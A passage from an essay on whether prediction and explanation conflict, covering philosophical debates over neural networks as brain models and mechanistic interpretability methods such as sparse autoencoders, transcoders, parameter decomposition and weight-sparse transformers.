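This example partly assumes what is in dispute, because it judges understanding by the accuracy of predictions. Crook and Kästner also count the ability to answer many kinds of questions and to control the phenomenon as part of understanding, but the example doesn't test Alice and Bob on those. Alice also has a formula she can read, whereas a trained network doesn't come with one.

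Crook and Kästner rely on reverse engineering for that problem. Their main example is the group of units that detect curves in the vision model Inception v1. These units involve more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers who studied them found an algorithm that takes a few sentences to describe, and rebuilt that part of the network by hand. Crook and Kästner acknowledge that the greatest uncertainty in their proposal is how useful such techniques are.

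They also point out that scientists seldom rely on one model. In a study of working memory, researchers trained networks with and without short-term changes in the strength of connections. Both kinds resisted distraction, but the networks with these changes were less impaired by losing connections and behaved more like the prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory by comparing the networks, without explaining every computation inside them.

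Pooling models in this way is a good answer to the worry that neural networks will reduce overall understanding of the brain, but the trade-off remains for anyone who needs a single model that is both accurate and readable. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Chirimuuta defends a trade-off between properties of individual models, while Crook and Kästner mainly deny that it extends to science as a whole.

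In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think the debate mixes several questions, including whether explanation requires understanding. Some philosophers hold that an inaccurate toy model explains a phenomenon if it gives insight into it. Others hold that a model can explain a phenomenon even if people barely understand the model. If the second group is right, Chirimuuta's cases show a loss of understanding but not necessarily of explanation.

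The difficulty may lie in the model or in how it corresponds to the brain. Colaço and colleagues cite a study by Sexton and Love, who connected activity from different brain areas to different layers of a vision network. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when it was connected to a late layer. So a network can predict neurons well without its successive layers matching successive stages of vision.

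### What counts as explaining a neural network

In this debate the network is a model of the brain. In mechanistic interpretability the network is itself the thing to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid explanation of this kind:

- It concerns the neural network itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
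- It refers to entities that really exist in the network. They call this condition "ontic".
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness." Under their formal definition, an explanation is faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This is too weak by itself, because Olah's memorizing transcoder matched the values after its one step but computed them differently. Elsewhere they require the causal structure to match at every stage, which fits Woodward's view better because it also covers what happens under intervention.

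The ontic condition conflicts with Chirimuuta's view that a model with false assumptions can provide understanding if it makes a complex system manageable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such idealizations can be useful for prediction or intuition, but don't count them as mechanistic explanations. People can therefore agree that a model is simple and inaccurate but disagree about whether it explains anything.

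Valid explanations can compete with each other. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mentions two research teams who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms that each seemed sound. The paper collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science as criteria for choosing between such explanations. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ assigns to the data it was built on, $P(x \mid E)$, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. Simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program.

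Another virtue is the ability to explain several observations together:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)} .$$

Suppose two coins always land the same way up. An explanation that includes this link gives "both heads" a probability of 1/2, while one that treats the coins separately gives it 1/4. Including the link therefore gains one bit.

A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it improves

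$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. With both terms in bits, an added exception that improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 5 bits to state makes the explanation worse. This guards against patching a theory each time it fails.

Several of these virtues are predictive, so on this account better prediction is part of what makes an explanation good. The conflict is between accuracy and simplicity, and an explanation needs both. A less accurate explanation can be better overall if it is much simpler, but its inaccuracy is still a fault. The acceptable amount of inaccuracy depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more exact one.

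If networks depended heavily on concepts that no human could learn, a trade-off between faithful and readable explanations would be unavoidable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption explanatory optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They don't argue that it is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is.

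This optimism is compatible with much of Chirimuuta's pessimism. She asks whether an expert can see a model's consequences without calculation, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people as much time as they need, along with good explanations and memory aids. People could therefore fully understand a network after years of work even if it never became intelligible in de Regt's sense.

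## The argument from sparse dictionaries, premise by premise

Sparse dictionaries look like a good test of the claim that prediction and explanation pull apart, because researchers have numbers for both sides. The argument has four premises:

1. Fidelity measures how well a dictionary predicts the network it describes.
2. Sparsity and interpretability scores measure how well the dictionary explains that network.
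3. Gaining on one side costs something on the other.
4. Better methods would not remove this cost.

If all four premises are true, predicting a network and explaining it necessarily conflict. Without the last premise, this conclusion holds only for present methods. Dissociation, the weakest version of the claim, can be established by a single clear case without any of the four premises.

### Whether fidelity is prediction

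"Prediction" describes a transcoder better than an SAE, because an SAE reconstructs its own input, which is closer to compression. Running the network on the output of either one gives a prediction of the network's behaviour.

Chirimuuta's decoders predict arm movements from the firing of neurons, and they can control a robotic arm even if nobody understands them. A replacement model instead predicts what another model will do, and researchers already have that model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know all of a network's weights and can compute its output for any input. An accurate copy that nobody can read is therefore of little use to interpretability. A replacement model's accuracy matters mainly because an inaccurate description is a worse explanation.

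On this reading, fidelity belongs to explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who count both accuracy and simplicity as virtues of an explanation, note that researchers judge SAEs mainly on these two. The trade-off is then between completeness, or how much of the network's activity a description covers, and simplicity, or how few parts it has. (This is broader than the completeness score for attribution graphs.)

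The same tension exists where both virtues have exact definitions. In the compact-proofs method, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a tight bound, but the proof is very long. Shorter proofs usually give looser bounds. A faithful account of the mechanism can both tighten the bound and shorten the proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models.

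Defenders of the argument can reply that a new name doesn't remove the tension, and that on Chirimuuta's view, understanding need not rest on true explanations. That view is reasonable for someone who wants a rough grasp of the brain, but it is harder to defend for dictionaries. Researchers use dictionaries to decide which features to remove or amplify, and a false account can lead them to change the wrong thing. The practical trade-off remains after this step, but as a conflict between two things we want from an explanation.

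### Whether the scores measure explanation

L0 and interpretability scores don't measure what a feature does. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random directions can score nearly as well as properly trained ones. Wang and colleagues found almost no link between interpretability scores and steering performance once they chose better features to steer with.

A short description may also explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original data but not obviously easier to understand. They also worry that some SAE features are effectively free parameters. If an active feature has little effect on the rest of the computation, changing its activation would leave the network's behaviour as before, so nothing in that behaviour supports that part of the explanation.

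The trade-off depends on how one measures simplicity. A lookup table is as simple as possible when simplicity is measured by the number of active features, but not when it is measured by description length in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe SAEs that use description length instead, which avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's width.

The premise is therefore too strong. L0 measures how many active features someone has to read, which affects how easy an explanation is to follow but not whether it is correct. If the scores are weak evidence of explanation, they are also weak evidence that a new method explains the model better.

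### Whether one costs the other

Part of this premise is true by construction, since a tighter limit on active features can never lower the best achievable error, though it may leave it unchanged. If a network used only 50 directions on every token, raising the limit from 50 to 100 active features would not reduce the error. The error that sparsity adds therefore depends on how many directions the network uses at once, so it can differ between networks and is not a general property of explanation.

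Better fidelity does not logically require lower interpretability scores. The larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of Ameisen and colleagues and the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues improved both at once.

These results are compatible with a practical trade-off at any fixed budget. They may also overstate the improvement in explanation, because when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the CLTs and the original model, the larger CLTs matched the original's responses no better than the smaller ones did.

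The argument supports only a practical trade-off between fidelity and the number of active features. Allowing more active features often lowers interpretability scores too, but there are enough exceptions that this looks like a common but not inevitable side effect.

### Organising the dictionary

Whether the trade-off is permanent depends partly on its cause. Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons why a trained network is hard to understand. Training produces the network without an explanation, and any explanation that researchers extract later may be too complicated to grasp. Better methods can supply a missing explanation, so only the complexity could make the trade-off permanent.

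Some of the complexity comes from the form of the dictionary. An ordinary SAE treats "dog" and "corgi" as unrelated entries, although every corgi is a dog. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attached a small SAE to each general feature:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big).$$

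Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of general feature $j$. The two matrices $\Pi_j$ map the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions and back. Within that space, the small SAE activates one of 16 or 64 specific features. The specific feature only has to describe what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

They trained this SAE on a billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It had lower reconstruction error and less feature absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs of various sizes, and it did less damage to the model's predictions. They also translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight most active features on the last token. On average, 7.8 out of a possible 16 features differed between two languages, compared with 9.3 for the ordinary SAE.

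However, the hierarchical SAE could use 32 general and 32 specific features on each token, while the ordinary one used 32 in total. Its more accurate description is still longer, but by less in bits than the feature count suggests. Identifying one of 16,384 general features takes 14 bits, and identifying one of its 16 specific features takes 4 more, so 32 such pairs take 576 bits. The ordinary SAE's 32 features take 448 bits, and 64 unrelated features would take 896.

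*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared architectures at the same L0. In the paper's own SAE, a feature can be active only when its more general parent is. At an L0 of 80, this SAE matched or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on reconstruction, splitting and absorption.

A flat dictionary with the same directions as the tree could use exactly the same features on every token, so the best flat dictionary is always at least as accurate as the best tree. The tree must therefore have beaten TopK because it helped training find a better dictionary, not because it allows better descriptions. This means some of the error measured in flat SAEs was due to the training method, which counts against the fourth premise.

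A neat hierarchy can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for time words such as "weekdays" and "morning" that looked like the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was weakly active on the political words, but the two features had no meaning in common.

Hierarchies reduce the trade-off but don't remove it. Muchane and colleagues say their reconstructions are still far from perfect, and they don't know whether this is a basic limit of dictionary learning.

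### Decomposing the weights

Another approach decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first such method split a network into components that were each as large as the network itself, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less memory.

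Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended that version to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ reads one direction and writes one direction, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece on each token. The loss penalizes both the number of needed pieces and any change in the model's output when the researchers wholly or partly remove the rest. They choose some removals at random and search for others that change the output as much as possible.

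About 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and on average the model needed 205 of them on each token. The table shows the prediction loss when different sets of pieces are kept and $\Delta$ is left out. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
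| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together nearly reproduce the original, but this doesn't show which ones matter for a given token. Keeping only the 205 needed pieces gives a short description but raises the loss by 0.23 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves say that every decomposition involves a trade-off between the number of parts and reconstruction quality.

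They also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and compared the increase in loss. Their method raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But they had trained their method to preserve the model's output, and the transcoders to match activations at each layer. When both were trained on the same objectives, their method no longer had a clear lead, though it did better when the test differed from the training objective.

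To test interpretability, the researchers had a language model pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given piece. The pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored those with an estimated importance below 0.1.

The method does seem to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary produces narrower features. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

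The description fails to predict the effects of some interventions. In a search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output had changed completely. The pieces therefore do matter in some rare combinations. Including them all would make the description more faithful but much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues think the shorter description is usually worth the loss of faithfulness, because it still predicts almost every case anyone is likely to care about.

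They suggest that a future version could rank the pieces, so that one decomposition gives both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones. Researchers would no longer have to choose a level of detail before training, but shorter descriptions would still be less accurate.

### Training a network that is easier to read

A more radical option is to change the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with almost all weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

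They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do it while every other unit was held at its average activation. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in this circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss on code.

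The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records which kind they are. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. Because this circuit is part of the model, studying it requires no transcoder and introduces no reconstruction error.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

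To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the existing model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. But this makes the sparse model a replacement model again, so someone has to check whether it works in the same way as the existing model.

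Even within a sparse model, a more accurate circuit needs more connections. Some parts of a small circuit may also be unreadable, although *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary models.

Another of the circuits shows how explanation can help prediction. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Simplifying a little, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give a signal of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. In a text of 50 tokens, two brackets give only 0.04, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that seemed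 simple, so this case may not be typical, but if better explanations meant worse predictions, we would expect the opposite result.

None of these approaches fully avoids the trade-off. Hierarchies reduce the error, weight decomposition shifts some of it to rare interventions, and sparse training replaces much of it with a loss in the network's abilities. In all of them, a more accurate description still has more parts. This supports a practical trade-off between completeness and simplicity, but it doesn't show that prediction and explanation must conflict. That would require proof that people can't understand an accurate description, however it is organised.

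### Accurate replacements with the wrong mechanism

The best evidence for the claim comes from replacements that match the original model's outputs but compute them differently, such as the CLT that skipped a step in the Boolean experiment and Olah's memorizing transcoder. This evidence doesn't depend on sparsity or interpretability scores.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a decomposition has one component for every text in the training data, and each component alone gives the original model's output on its text. This decomposition reproduces the original model's outputs on all the training data with only one active component per text. It explains nothing about how the original model works, because one could construct it without looking inside that model.

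Cases like these are enough to show dissociation. In the example by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training lowered the error by making the directions wrong, but this conflict isn't necessary. It arises because the number of active features is set too low, and with enough of them the correct dictionary has no error. The conflict may still be common in practice, because nobody knows the correct setting for a real language model.

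The obvious reply is that these replacements predict well only on a narrow set of questions. The simplified Boolean shortcut and the memorizing transcoder both fail when their inputs change slightly. The made-up components don't apply to new texts, and they also fail when combined. Suppose the original doubles its input, and the decomposition has a separate "multiply by 2" component for each of two inputs, 1 and 3. With both components in place, the weights add up to 4, so the output for 1 is 4 instead of 2. Adding a component that the model didn't need for that input would not have changed the output.

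If better prediction includes accuracy on new inputs and on the effects of interventions, testing for it would have exposed all of these errors. On this view, the replacements are bad explanations because they predict poorly on anything outside their training data.

### Two algorithms that agree on every input

The reply is harder to defend when two different mechanisms agree on every possible input. The original in Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder with a skip connection could compute it as

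$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x ,$$

where $-x$ is the skip connection. For positive $x$ this gives $2x - x = x$, and for negative $x$ it gives $0 - x = -x$. The two formulas agree for every number. They also have the same slope everywhere except at zero, where neither has one, so comparing Jacobians would not reveal the difference. The sparsity penalty even favours the formula with the skip connection, because it needs no active feature when $x$ is negative.

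Setting $\text{ReLU}(x)$ to zero does separate them:

| Mechanism | Output at $x = -3$ | Output at $x = 3$ | Output at $x = 3$ with $\text{ReLU}(x)$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$ | 3 | 3 | −3 |

So no number of new inputs is guaranteed to expose a wrong mechanism. The reply works here only if prediction includes the effects of changing parts inside the layer.

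One can object that this makes the reply true by definition, since anyone who can predict the effect of changing each part already knows the mechanism. The objection is partly right, because the interventionist view treats explanation as a kind of prediction. The reply is still useful, because researchers can run these interventions and find that their predictions were wrong.

The two formulas predict equally well in the ordinary sense of getting from inputs to outputs, but only one describes how the original works.

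How much this matters depends on what you want to know. Both formulas correctly show that the layer computes an absolute value. But you can't rely on the formula with the skip connection to predict the effect of removing a neuron from the original layer, because it has no counterpart to $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ and gives the wrong answer for the part that the two formulas share.
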